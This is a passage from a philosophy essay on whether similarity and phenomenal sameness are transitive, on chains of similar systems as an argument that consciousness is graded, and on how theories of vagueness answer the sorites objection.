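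So seeing orange 23 next to orange 24 can be just like seeing orange 27 next to orange 28. As evidence, Papineau cites the finding that when people see colours one after the other, most can reliably judge only a few dozen the same or different. Defenders of the usual view attribute this to memory. Papineau accepts that memory may be part of the explanation, so the result does not show which account is right.

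If Papineau is right, Armstrong's samples need not involve a contradiction in experience. A, B and C can all produce the same response when seen alone, and the observer registers a difference only when A and C are side by side. Producing the same response when seen alone is a transitive relation, even though having no visible difference side by side may not be.

In a long series from red to yellow, however, the single response must change somewhere, even between patches that look the same side by side. It need not always change at the same point. *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov, 2015) suggests that when people classify things, what they are shown determines only the probability of each answer. The probability of "red" could fall slightly from one patch to the next, with no patch at which everyone switches.

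### Looking for a chain in the laboratory

Philosophers usually describe these trios as familiar facts of experience. Dzhafarov and Perry tried to find one in an experiment, using the positions of dots rather than colours. They had three observers, one of whom was Perry.

Each observer saw three circles on a dark screen, each with a fixed dot at its centre and a movable dot off to one side. The observer used a trackball to move the dot in one circle until its position seemed to match the position in another, then adjusted the third circle to match the one they had just set. They kept going around the circles in this way, making 219 adjustments per session. Before each adjustment, the computer shifted the dot at random so that the observer could not leave it where it was. Each observer completed ten sessions clockwise and ten anticlockwise.

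If matching is transitive, going round the three circles should bring the dot back to where it started, apart from random error, whereas the dot should tend to drift if differences too small to notice add up. Dzhafarov and Perry compared each setting with the next setting in the same circle and ran 108 statistical tests for drift. Two were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly five expected by chance, and none at the 1% level. They estimated that the tests would almost certainly have detected a steady drift of one pixel per round, about the smallest separation that normal eyes can resolve.

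Dzhafarov and Perry accept that an experiment cannot prove that no such chains exist, because a drift could be too small to detect or could keep changing direction. They claim only that nobody has evidence of such a chain. Their result also depends on how they define a match. People give varying answers about the same pair, so a single judgement of "same" does not count as a match. In this experiment, the match for a dot is the centre of the positions that an observer would choose over many attempts.

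When observers answer "same" or "different" instead, the match for a stimulus on one side is the stimulus on the other side that they least often call different from it. Dzhafarov's theory adds an assumption called regular minimality, which is that each stimulus has exactly one match, and that if y is the match for x, then x is the match for y. This is not mathematically necessary, but Dzhafarov and Perry know of no data that violate it.

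The invented figures below show how often an observer calls two patches different.

| | Right 1 | Right 2 | Right 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Left 2 | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Left 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The lowest figure in each row is also the lowest in its column, so regular minimality holds. Each left patch matches only the right patch with the same number, so a chain of matches never reaches a patch with a different number. If we instead say that two patches match when the observer calls them different less than half the time, patch 1 matches patch 2 and patch 2 matches patch 3, but patch 1 does not match patch 3. Whether matching is transitive for these judgements therefore depends on how we define a match.

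With more than two places on the screen, the theory needs stronger conditions. Every stimulus must have matches in the other places that also match each other, and two stimuli in the same place that both match a third must be the same. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021) states a theorem that no chain of the kind Armstrong described can exist under these conditions.

Dzhafarov and Perry think that using a cut-off to show that matching is non-transitive is like calling numerical equality non-transitive because approximate equality is. The comparison is fair, but Armstrong and Jonah were concerned with what a person sees on one occasion, and the centre of hundreds of settings need not reflect how anything looked on any one occasion. The experiment is a stronger objection to the claim that failures of transitivity are an established fact. The theory behind it also casts doubt on de Clercq and Horsten's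 assumption about the distance d. If even the slightest move away from a match makes people more likely to answer "different", then every difference affects their answers over many trials.

### From looks to feelings

Even if "looks the same as" is not transitive, it doesn't follow that "feels the same as" is not transitive. Deutsch (2005), in *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, thinks it does follow. He uses series of colour patches to argue that "has the same phenomenal character as" is not transitive, where phenomenal character is what an experience is like. He uses this conclusion against some versions of intentionalism, the view that what an experience represents fully determines what it is like. Representing exactly the same thing is transitive, so if phenomenal character were just what an experience represents, sameness of character would be transitive too.

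Sebastian (2018), in *Access, phenomenology and sorites*, grants that "looks the same as" is not transitive but resists Deutsch's conclusion. He distinguishes what an experience is like from a person's cognitive access to it, and links looks to access. On this view, sameness in what experiences are like can be transitive even if people's judgements about looks are not. Neels (2021), in *Goff's Revelation Thesis and the Epistemology of Colour Discrimination*, likewise argues that phenomenal properties can differ even when nobody can tell them apart.

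Farkas argues that someone can fail to tell two experiences apart even though they feel different. Suppose someone sees a teacup at one o'clock. By two o'clock she has completely forgotten it, and she is delirious and seeing monsters. She has no evidence that her present experience differs from the earlier one, but the two are plainly not alike. Even with an ordinary memory, most people need to take a piece of their curtains to the shop to match the shade exactly. A failure to notice a difference may therefore be due to memory or attention, and in such cases it is little evidence of how the experiences felt.

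Whether "feels the same as" is transitive matters when we compare creatures, because nobody can have a person's pain and a fish's pain together and check whether they match. A series of experiences could start with a human pain and pass through slightly simpler states to one that feels nothing like it. If "feels the same as" is transitive, it is an equivalence relation, and each of its classes is a kind of experience in a strict sense. These kinds are much narrower than pain, which covers many different feelings as red covers many shades. Transitivity would then mean that somewhere in the series two neighbouring states must belong to different kinds, and so feel different, even if nobody could notice the difference.

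If the relation is not transitive, each state in the series could feel the same as the next even though the states do not all involve the same kind of experience. We could still define kinds by Goodman's 1951 method, which counts two experiences as the same only if they match exactly the same experiences. But two experiences that match each other could then belong to different kinds, because one might also match a state further along the series that the other does not.

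On either view, every state in the series is an experience. A state that feels like nothing cannot feel the same as a pain, so anyone who says that a worm's state feels the same as a fish's pain has already assumed that the worm is conscious. We can observe that the two animals have similar nerves or react to injury in similar ways, but these similarities between systems could hold even if one of the animals felt nothing.

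## The argument from a chain of similar systems to graded experience

Since similar nerves and behaviour do not guarantee similar experience, an argument from similarity needs a premise that connects the two. In the reconstructed argument, this is premise 3:

1. A series of systems runs from a paradigm case of consciousness, such as a waking adult human, to a system that seems clearly nonconscious, such as a microbe.
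2. Each system in the series is very similar to the next in every respect that matters to consciousness.
3. Where those respects hardly change, consciousness hardly changes.
4. The first system is conscious and the last is not.
5. Therefore, the change in consciousness takes place gradually, over many steps of the series.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 can all be true because the approximate similarity in premise 2 is not transitive. If it were, the human would be very similar to the microbe in every respect that matters to consciousness, and it would be hard to see how only one of them could be conscious. We can therefore accept continuity without calling everything conscious. But non-transitivity does not establish the conclusion, because the same three premises could be true if consciousness stopped abruptly between two neighbours, a possibility that only premise 3 rules out.

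Premise 3 needs the wording "hardly changes" rather than "does not change", because if neighbours never differed in consciousness, the ends of the chain could not differ either. The premise must therefore allow small changes in consciousness, which are possible only if consciousness comes in degrees. Someone who thinks that every system simply is or is not conscious will object that the premise assumes the argument's conclusion, so a defender needs independent reasons for it.

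### Eleven systems

Suppose a single score measured everything that matters to consciousness, and eleven systems had scores from 1.0 (the human) to 0.0 (the microbe). Two systems count as similar if their scores differ by at most 0.3.

| System | Score | Difference from previous system | Difference from system 1 | Similar to system 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | – | 0.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
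| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | No |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | No |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | No |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| 11 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | No |

Each system is equally similar to the next, so someone who compared only neighbours would never find a reason to stop. Comparisons with the human, however, give a different result at each step. System 5 is as close to system 4 as system 4 is to system 3, but system 4 is already at the maximum allowed distance of 0.3 from the human. System 5's closeness to system 4 shows only that system 5 is within 0.4 of the human. A system can therefore be similar enough to the paradigm case even if its neighbour is not.

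One might argue that dogs are conscious because they are like us, fish because they are like dogs, and insects because they are like fish. Each step after the first treats the previous animal as a new paradigm case and ignores how much it already differs from us. Using fish as a paradigm case would be reasonable if we had separate evidence that they are conscious, but not if the only evidence is that they resemble dogs.

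The table doesn't show whether consciousness is graded. If a system were conscious whenever it scored at least 0.7, there would be a sharp boundary between systems 4 and 5, and similarity would still be non-transitive. Comparing each system with both ends of the chain doesn't reliably identify borderline cases either, because the result depends on the limit chosen for similarity. Systems 8 to 11 are similar to the microbe, which leaves systems 5 to 7 similar to neither end, but if we raise the limit to 0.5, system 6 is similar to both.

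Researchers who ask whether computers are conscious compare them with both humans and nonconscious systems. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes one approach that treats computational similarity to humans as evidence of consciousness, without specifying how much similarity is enough. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that language models are not conscious, based on how close they are to nonconscious systems.

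### The same series with a different conclusion

Schwitzgebel describes a simpler way to use such a series in a blog post, *Slippery Slope Arguments and Discretely Countable Subjects of Experience* (2018). One starts with an obviously conscious system, imagines a series of small changes that leads to a disputed one, and concludes that the disputed system is conscious too, because it is implausible that consciousness would vanish at any single step. Starting with an obviously nonconscious system leads to the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning. His toy example removes one molecule at a time from a human being until a single proton is left.

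The recipe has no equivalent of premise 4, because it is meant to settle the status of the last system. Schwitzgebel worried about such arguments and did not endorse them. He noted that they are generally misleading for vague words, since a smooth series of shades from red to blue doesn't show that blue is red. They are more tempting for consciousness because it seems to be all or nothing. Following John Searle, he compared this to having money, since having a penny is still different from having none. A reader replied that there is no straight answer to whether some people have money, such as someone who has only a Roman denarius. Schwitzgebel agreed and said he could discard the analogy.

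One of Schwitzgebel's series concerns the number of conscious subjects. A hundred humanoid robots, each as independent as a person, exchange more and more information with a central computer until they are limbs of one integrated system. If the series starts with a hundred subjects and ends with one, it is hard to say what happens in between. One could deny that it starts with a hundred or ends with one, accept that a tiny increase in integration merges a hundred subjects into one, or look for stages with intermediate numbers of subjects. Schwitzgebel was increasingly drawn to a fourth option, that subjects do not always come in whole numbers, though he was not sure he could make sense of it. This option is closer to the graded conclusion than the recipe is, but neither he nor Godfrey-Smith puts the point in terms of transitivity.

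Clifford's argument from the line of descent led him to a kind of panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature, so he in effect rejected premise 4. Integrated Information Theory, which equates consciousness with a measure of how integrated a system is, also implies that experience is very widespread. Godfrey-Smith notes that, on this theory, even some everyday artifacts are integrated to some degree, and any amount above zero brings a tiny amount of experience.

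The series itself cannot show whether Clifford was right. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015), which is about whether people would survive the transfer of their minds to machines, points out that a sorites argument has as a premise that the two ends of the series differ. Nobody can therefore appeal to the paradox while people still dispute whether the ends differ.

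Premise 4 therefore needs its own support, and it is easier to support for some endpoints than for others. Godfrey-Smith's example of something that definitely has no experience is an armchair. Microbes are a less clear case, because all cellular life senses its surroundings and responds in ways that serve its own needs. He calls this minimal cognition and thinks it brings with it part of what makes up experience, although he still doesn't count bacteria as having experience. But no line of descent leads from a human to an armchair, and the series that ends in a proton passes through many partly dismantled people. The chain that actually existed, from humans back to microbes, has a more disputed endpoint.

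### Is there an unbroken chain?

Living animals do not form a chain of this kind. Evolution branches, so a living fish is our distant cousin, not our ancestor. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) repeats the usual warning against picturing evolution as a ladder, though he asks whether some important inventions might still fall into a natural order. Godfrey-Smith (2021) also observes that no organism today has a partial nervous system, although nervous systems almost certainly evolved slowly. If nervous systems matter to consciousness, some of the most useful intermediate cases are missing.

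Ancestors fill these gaps. Schwitzgebel once heard an ethologist suggest that toads are conscious and frogs are not, and he replied that one could construct a fine-grained series from toad to frog. Such a series did exist, since any toad and any frog have a common ancestor, and one can trace a line of parents back from the toad to that ancestor and then forward to the frog. But we cannot examine most of the animals in it. There are breaks between the nervous systems we find today, and we infer past continuity from what we know about how complex traits evolve. The greenish warblers are the reverse case, since their series looks continuous today but turned out to have had breaks in the past.

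Even in an unbroken line of descent, the relevant features need not increase steadily. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a rule that counts an animal as a mammal if it has at least five of ten typical features. Mammals descend from therapsids, an extinct group that came between reptiles and mammals. During the long transition, animals that passed the test would have mated with animals that failed it, so a mammal could have had therapsid offspring whose own offspring were mammals. Similarly, if consciousness had a precise cut-off, there would have been a first conscious ancestor, but some of its descendants in our own line might not have been conscious.

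An embryo's development forms a chain within a single individual. The fertilised egg is presumably not conscious and the baby presumably is, but Schwitzgebel sees no obvious transition point between them, since it is not clear that birth changes the brain enough. The brain may change much more in one week than in the next. This does not break the chain, because we can compare the embryo with itself at shorter intervals, such as every second. But a change that is gradual from second to second could still be over within a day.

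### Which respects matter?

Without an accepted theory of consciousness, we don't know what premise 2's "every respect that matters to consciousness" includes. If the phrase means whatever decides whether a system is conscious, believers in a sharp boundary will say that the two systems on either side of it differ in exactly that respect. Calling those systems "relevantly similar" then comes close to assuming the answer. If the phrase means overall resemblance in body, brain and behaviour, we can check the premise, but two things can be very similar overall and differ in the one way that counts, as when a key with one notch filed down no longer opens its lock.

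The series of ancestors avoids part of this problem. A child usually differs only slightly from its parent in anatomy, chemistry and the way its nerves work, so premise 2 is plausible whichever biological features turn out to matter. A small difference in one of those features could still have a large effect on consciousness, which would be a problem for premise 3.

The eleven scores also depended on the assumption that everything relevant lies on one scale. In *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), the philosopher Peter Carruthers points out that different animals' minds resemble ours in different respects. Godfrey-Smith rejects the single scale too. He holds that organisms do not have degrees of sentience such as 0.6 or 0.2, and that we cannot even rank flowering plants above sponges and below anemones.

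Weighing different respects of similarity is a bigger problem for comparisons with the paradigm case than for comparisons between neighbours in a chain. Suppose that two respects matter and that a human, the paradigm case, scores 1.0 in both. One animal scores 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. Which of them is more like a human depends on how much weight we give each respect. But we can build a chain without weights, because neighbours only have to be close in each respect separately. Steps of 0.1 can lead from the human to either animal.

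Carruthers thinks it makes no sense to say that an animal's mental states are phenomenally conscious to some degree. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, and compares consciousness to biological complexity, which varies in body plan, genetics and life cycle. There is no second most complex organism, but complexity still comes in degrees along each of these dimensions. His comparison shows that something can come in degrees without having a single ranking, though Carruthers could reply that consciousness is not like complexity.

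It may even be indeterminate which similarities matter for consciousness. Birch (2022) considers a form of materialism on which consciousness is a physical property that we cannot identify by reflection alone. He argues that the concept of consciousness may then be indeterminate between a property of neurons that is distinctive of mammals and a functional property that many more animals share. A bird could share the functional property with a mammal but lack the neural one.

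### Almost the same function

Cuda and Chalmers imagine replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial neurons that do the same job. Each replacement is meant to leave the brain's functional organisation, the respect that matters here, exactly the same. It seems implausible that consciousness would suddenly disappear when one particular neuron is replaced, or that it would slowly fade while the person went on talking about it as before. They conclude that someone with an entirely artificial brain would still be conscious. The non-transitivity of similarity is no objection to this argument, because having exactly the same functional organisation is a transitive relation.

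Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, denies that the artificial neurons would do exactly the same job. Timing is part of what a brain does, and a process in the new hardware might take a millisecond longer or be slightly out of sync with another. Functional similarity is therefore a matter of degree. Small differences would build up as the replacement went on, and experience might change, in his words, "First a little, then a lot." If he is right, the series is a chain of approximately similar systems, and its ends may differ considerably in function.

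Chalmers argues that a close approximation is good enough. Biological neurons are noisy, so the same operation can have a range of results, and an artificial neuron only has to produce a result within that range. This answers the worry about accumulation well, because Chalmers compares each replacement with the original rather than with the previous one. Godfrey-Smith responds that this argument covers only single operations. Living neurons change through their own activity, so small differences could compound over time.

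He accepts that none of this shows that biological details matter to consciousness, and that it only removes one reason for thinking they do not. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, also doubts Chalmers's argument, although he considers it the strongest one for the view that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of.

### Why consciousness might change slowly

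Most of the argument's weight rests on premise 3. To state it more precisely, let s(x) be a system's score in the relevant respects and c(x) its amount of consciousness, both between 0 and 1. For some fixed number K, and for any two neighbours x and y:

|c(x) − c(y)| ≤ K × |s(x) − s(y)|

K limits how much consciousness can change for a given change in the score. In the eleven-system example, neighbours' scores differ by 0.1. If K = 1, consciousness can change by at most 0.1 per step, so it must fall by exactly 0.1 at each step to get from 1 to 0 in ten steps. If K = 2, the change must take at least five steps. If K = 10, the whole change can happen in one step, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

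Adding more systems helps if K stays the same. With K = 10 and steps of 0.01, the change takes at least ten steps. But no generation comes between a parent and its child, so we can't divide the series of ancestors indefinitely. We can infer from the similarity of neighbours that the differences in s are small, but we can't infer K. A small change in temperature, for example, has little effect on water at 20°C but a large effect at the freezing point.

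Godfrey-Smith expects gradual change because a sudden switch in experience during smooth biological change seems dualistic, as if experience were something separate from the biology. He allows an exception if the biology itself includes an abrupt change, such as a phase transition. Jonathan Birch finds this reasoning hard for a materialist to resist. In *The hatching of consciousness* (2021), he says that a threshold with "parents out, offspring in" would seem arbitrary and inexplicable. But he also cannot understand what it would be for an animal neither determinately to feel nor determinately not to feel. His example is the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons and sweeps its head from side to side to find where a smell is stronger. He thinks this difficulty comes with accepting materialism, so a dualist could avoid it by rejecting premise 3.

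Another reason for accepting premise 3 is an analogy with life. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, imagines two peoples before modern science, one that holds water sacred and one that holds life sacred. When chemists discover that water is H₂O, the first people know what to keep valuing. Biologists give the second people an 800-page textbook about metabolism, growth, reproduction and much else, and the people disagree about what counts as alive, with viruses and bacterial spores among the doubtful cases. Muehlhauser expects the explanation of consciousness to look more like that of life, with no clear dividing line. He asks whether a single genetic mutation is likely to have separated creatures with no experience from creatures with some, and whether there is likely to be one moment in a foetus's development before which it has no experience.

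Muehlhauser says he has no "knock-down argument" and is only moderately confident. The analogy with life shows that people can mistake a cluster of processes for a single all-or-nothing thing. But biologists learned that life is a cluster by finding out how living things work, and nobody has an equally well-supported account of consciousness. Birch thinks we can still ask whether the worm feels anything even when we know how it steers.

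Supporters of a gradual change also disagree about what came before full consciousness. In *Consciousness and Evolution*, the philosopher Colin McGinn describes a "semi-consciousness" that moved animals to act, though less strongly than consciousness does, and gradually became the consciousness we know. On Godfrey-Smith's account, features such as sensing, a point of view and large-scale patterns of brain activity could each have developed separately before coming together as experience, so there need not have been a faint early form of it.

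### How gradual is the conclusion?

Even if experience arose gradually, the intermediate animals might all be extinct, leaving only animals that clearly have experience and animals that clearly lack it. Godfrey-Smith says in his 2023 talk that gradual origins suggest, but do not imply, that consciousness is present in degrees today. He also allows that experience may have arisen gradually but recently, from sophisticated abilities found in only a few groups of animals.

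In the same talk, he distinguishes two kinds of gradualism. In weak gradualism, there is a sharp line between having no experience and having a minimal amount, with gradations above it. In strong gradualism, which he thinks is more likely to be true, there is no such line. The formula for premise 3 supports only weak gradualism. When K = 1, the amount of consciousness changes only slightly from each system to the next, but there is still a sharp line at the last step, because system 10 has 0.1 of the full amount and system 11 has none.

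To get from weak to strong gradualism, we need a different premise, about whether consciousness is present and not just how much of it there is. It would be that a difference as small as the one between neighbours never separates a determinately conscious system from a determinately nonconscious one. The tolerance premise says that if one system is conscious, so is its neighbour. The new premise is weaker because it allows borderline cases between the two ends. But the intuition behind it, that such a small difference could not matter so much, seems to support the tolerance premise just as well.

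## The sorites objection and the replies from theories of vagueness

The tolerance premise leads to problems whichever end of a chain one starts from. Starting from the human in the eleven-system series, it implies after ten steps that the microbe is conscious. A finer series could continue from the microbe to a stone, changing a few molecules at a time, and the premise would then imply that the stone is conscious too.

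Starting from the stone gives the opposite result. The stone is not conscious, and rearranging a few molecules never seems enough to create experience where there was none. Repeating that step through the microbe and the animals leads to the conclusion that the human is not conscious either. The two arguments have the same form and equally plausible premises, but together they imply that everything in the series is conscious and that nothing is. The sorites objection is that the argument from similarity relies on the same small steps, and steps that lead to both conclusions cannot be trusted to show that experience is graded.

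One could accept the sorites argument in one direction and reject it in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler did this with the heap in 1979 and concluded that there are no heaps. For consciousness, the corresponding positions are panpsychism and eliminativism, the view that nothing is conscious. Schwitzgebel doubts that panpsychism removes the problem. A panpsychist who thinks that single electrons are conscious must still say which combinations of particles are conscious. Unless every combination is conscious, however scattered, some are and others are not, and small changes lead from one kind to the other.

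### Why non-transitivity is not a complete reply

The sorites does not assume that similarity is transitive, so pointing out that similarity is non-transitive does not refute an argument that uses a chain of similar systems. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the sorites uses only modus ponens and cut, a rule that lets the conclusion of one step serve as a premise of the next. Similarity is only a reason for believing the argument's "if" statements, and someone might believe them for other reasons.

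Suppose a system is conscious exactly when it is similar enough to a paradigm case, such as a human. Non-transitivity then does show that the tolerance premise is false. The reason to accept the premise would be that if x is similar to the human, and y is similar to x, then y must be similar to the human. This is transitivity with one term held fixed, and it fails at the step from system 4, which is just within the limit of 0.3, to system 5, which is outside it.

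However, few people think that similarity to a human is what makes a system conscious. If fish feel pain, they would feel it even if humans had never existed. The limit of 0.3 is also a problem, because "similar enough" is itself open to a sorites argument. If a system that differs from the human by 0.3 is similar enough, it is hard to see why one that differs by 0.301 is not. Starting from no difference and adding a thousandth at a time, we conclude after a thousand steps that the microbe is similar enough to a human.

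If a yes/no property changes along a chain of similar systems, it must differ between two neighbours. So if every system either is or is not conscious, the tolerance premise fails somewhere. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov add that the premise can hold everywhere except at the boundary if the steps can vary in length. In one of their examples, Max consistently sorts the numbers from 0 to 1 into "close to 1" and "not close to 1", and never calls a number close while calling a larger one not close. His answers must change at some number v. Suppose he counts v itself as close to 1. For any number below v, there is a slightly larger number that he also calls not close, because a step can always be made too short to reach v. But no fixed step length works for every number below v. In a line of descent, the steps do not shrink near the boundary, so one of them must cross it.

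### Is "conscious" a vague word?

People usually conclude from the paradox of the heap that "heap" is vague, and few conclude that there is a sharp boundary between heaps and smaller piles. Perkins, in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, reasons in the same way about when a fetus becomes conscious. He divides the months between its clearly nonconscious and clearly conscious stages into picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. In one picosecond, even the fastest nerve impulse moves only about the width of an atom. Perkins finds it embarrassing to ask at which picosecond the fetus became conscious, just as it is embarrassing to ask exactly when a man became bald. He concludes that at some picoseconds it is vague whether the fetus is conscious.

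If he is right, the sorites objection somewhat supports the strong gradualist, who believes in borderline cases. But the embarrassment is weaker evidence here than for baldness, because we don't know what consciousness depends on and may be missing a fact that would make the question sensible. Small steps alone also don't make a term vague. Schwitzgebel points out that 3.9 followed by any finite number of nines is still not exactly four. Perkins expects that future science could describe every change in the fetus's brain without revealing a unique picosecond at which "phenomenally conscious" first applies. That is plausible if consciousness depends on ordinary brain processes, but it is a prediction about a theory nobody has yet.

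Even if "conscious" is vague, what this implies about experience depends on what vagueness is.

### Epistemicism

Epistemicists think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. Suppose system 4 is the last conscious system in the series. Then "If system 4 is conscious, so is system 5" is false, the other nine "if" statements are true, and classical logic needs no changes.

Timothy Williamson, the best-known modern epistemicist, explains our ignorance by a margin for error. He argues that we can know a system is conscious only if its neighbours are conscious too, because otherwise we would be right only by luck. System 4 has a nonconscious neighbour, so we could know that systems 1 to 3 are conscious but not that system 4 is. This principle resembles the tolerance premise, but it does not imply that a microbe is conscious. It implies that if we know one system is conscious,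 the next is conscious too, though we may be unable to know that it is.

Williamson thinks the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that how use determines the boundary would have to be unknowable, not just unknown. We could test a proposed rule only by checking whether it put the boundary in the right place, which we can't do.

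The appeal to use is also a poor explanation of where experience begins. If English speakers had used "conscious" slightly differently, the word might have applied to system 5, but what system 5 feels would have been the same. Use could explain a sharp boundary for the word, but a sharp boundary in experience itself would have to exist independently of how people speak.

According to epistemicism, every system determinately is or is not conscious. This rules out borderline cases in the sense used so far, but not degrees of consciousness above the boundary. Schwitzgebel suggests that epistemicists could restate his question as whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like "in the lowest-energy orbital", where an electron either is or is not in that orbital. He thinks it is more like "green", whose exact boundary, if it has one, is hard to find and seldom matters to us.

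### Supervaluationism

Supervaluationists hold that our use of a vague word doesn't settle where to draw the line. They count a sentence as true if it is true on all acceptable ways of drawing the line, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose it is acceptable to draw the line for "conscious" after system 4, 5, 6 or 7.

| Sentence | After 4 | After 5 | After 6 | After 7 | Result |
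|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 4 is conscious | True | True | True | True | True |
| System 6 is conscious | False | False | True | True | Neither |
| System 8 is conscious | False | False | False | False | False |
| If system 5 is conscious, so is system 6 | True | False | True | True | Neither |
| Some conscious system is followed by a nonconscious one | True | True | True | True | True |

Systems 5, 6 and 7 are borderline cases. The tolerance premise is false as a general claim, because wherever we draw the line, one step crosses it. But none of the ten steps is false for every acceptable placement of the line, which may be why we cannot find a faulty one.

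The last row looks like an admission that there is a sharp boundary. Supervaluationists reply that a boundary is sharp only if the same system is the last conscious one on every acceptable way of drawing the line, and no system is. Their critics find it strange that "some system is the last conscious one" could be true when "this system is the last conscious one" is not true of any particular system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosanna Keefe accepts this as a drawback of supervaluationism, which she thinks does better overall than its rivals.

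Supervaluationists often locate vagueness in language. Someone walking down Mount Everest a millimetre at a time would find no point where the mountain clearly ends. On this view, the rock itself is not indeterminate, but nobody has decided exactly which portion of the earth "Everest" names. Perkins applies the same idea to consciousness. In his preferred version of supervaluationism, it is never vague whether a thing has a given property. A borderline system determinately has some property, but it is vague whether that property counts as a phenomenal character. For example, a functionalist could start with a functional property that clearly is a phenomenal character and remove parts of its role until it is unclear whether the resulting property is still one.

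This lets the strong gradualist accept borderline cases, but only because the word is imprecise. System 6 has a definite property, and our concept of experience doesn't settle whether to include it. The system is not halfway between feeling and not feeling. Many people would object that whether system 6 feels anything cannot depend on how we make a word precise.

### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists allow sentences to be partly true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, the standard degrees of truth in fuzzy logics are the real numbers from 0 to 1. We can treat the score of each of the eleven systems as the degree to which it is true that the system is conscious. "System 1 is conscious" then has degree 1.0, "system 2 is conscious" has degree 0.9, and so on down to 0.0 for the microbe.

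If P has degree a and Q has degree b, a rule that comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gives "if P then Q" the degree:

min(1, 1 − a + b)

"If P, then Q" is completely true when Q is at least as true as P. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between P's degree and Q's. For "if system 1 is conscious, so is system 2", this gives 1 − 1.0 + 0.9 = 0.9. The degree to which each system is conscious drops by 0.1 at every step, so all ten "if" statements have degree 0.9. The steps in the upward sorites, such as "if system 11 is not conscious, neither is system 10", also have degree 0.9, because the degree of "not P" is 1 minus P's degree.

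It follows from the rule that if P has degree a and "if P then Q" has degree c, then Q has a degree of at least a + c − 1. If the first premise is completely true and each conditional has degree 0.9, the guaranteed minimum is 0.9 after one step, 0.8 after two and 0 after ten. Ten nearly true steps can therefore lead to a completely false conclusion. The fact that each step is nearly true is a good explanation of why it is tempting.

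Degree theorists disagree about whether the sorites argument is valid. If an argument is valid when completely true premises would guarantee a completely true conclusion, the sorites is valid, but its "if" premises are not completely true. Kenton Machina proposed in 1976 that the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as true as its least true premise. By that standard the sorites is invalid, because its least true premise is true to degree 0.9 and its conclusion is true to degree 0.

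*Tolerance and degrees of truth* (2022) describes logics that block the paradox by making logical consequence, rather than similarity, non-transitive. These logics accept each step of the sorites but reject the cut rule. Suppose a premise needs a degree of truth of at least 0.7 but a conclusion only needs one above 0.3. From "system 4 is conscious" (0.7) we may conclude "system 5 is conscious" (0.6), but we may not use that conclusion as a premise. The drawback is that we cannot always reason further from what we have already inferred.

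Degrees of truth are different from degrees of consciousness. It could be completely true that system 6 is conscious even if its experience is very dim, whereas a truth degree of 0.5 would make it a borderline case. Degree theory supports graded experience only if the truth of "it is conscious" varies because the amount of experience does, as the truth of "he is bald" might vary with how much hair a man has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dominic Hyde uses infinitely many values without believing in degrees of truth, so using such values does not by itself establish anything about experience.

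It is also unclear what justifies giving system 5 a degree of truth of 0.6 rather than 0.58. We cannot always rank degrees of truth, either. For example, two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness so that neither is redder than the other. Godfrey-Smith and Carruthers have similar doubts about ranking animals' minds on a single scale.

### Graded similarity

Similarity can also come in degrees, which avoids having to choose a limit such as 0.3. Ruspini (2013), in *Possibility as Similarity*, explains fuzzy logic in terms of how closely possible situations resemble each other. Ordinary logic treats "it is 28°C", "it is 29°C" and "it is below freezing" simply as three incompatible statements, although someone deciding what to wear would treat the first two as nearly the same. Ruspini gives each pair of situations a similarity between 0 and 1. He thinks it would be surprising if two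 situations were highly dissimilar when both were highly similar to a third. One of the rules he considers for this is:

sim(x, z) ≥ sim(x, y) + sim(y, z) − 1

The rule is the triangle inequality in another form. If the distance between two things is 1 minus their similarity, the inequality for distances is:

1 − sim(x, z) ≤ (1 − sim(x, y)) + (1 − sim(y, z))

Rearranging it gives the rule for similarity. If similarity could only be 0 or 1, the rule would be ordinary transitivity, because 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With values in between, the rule is a weaker form of transitivity. Neighbours in the eleven-system series have a similarity of 0.9, so systems two steps apart must have a similarity of at least 0.8, and systems ten steps apart may have a similarity of 0.

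Suppose that the degree to which it is true that a system is conscious is its similarity to the human, h. If y and z are neighbours, the rule then implies:

1 − sim(h, y) + sim(h, z) ≥ sim(y, z)

The left side is Łukasiewicz's formula for "if y is conscious, so is z", before the cap at 1. Each "if" statement is therefore true to at least the degree that the two neighbours are similar. One can accept this graded version of tolerance without absurdity, but it still assumes that consciousness depends on similarity to a human.

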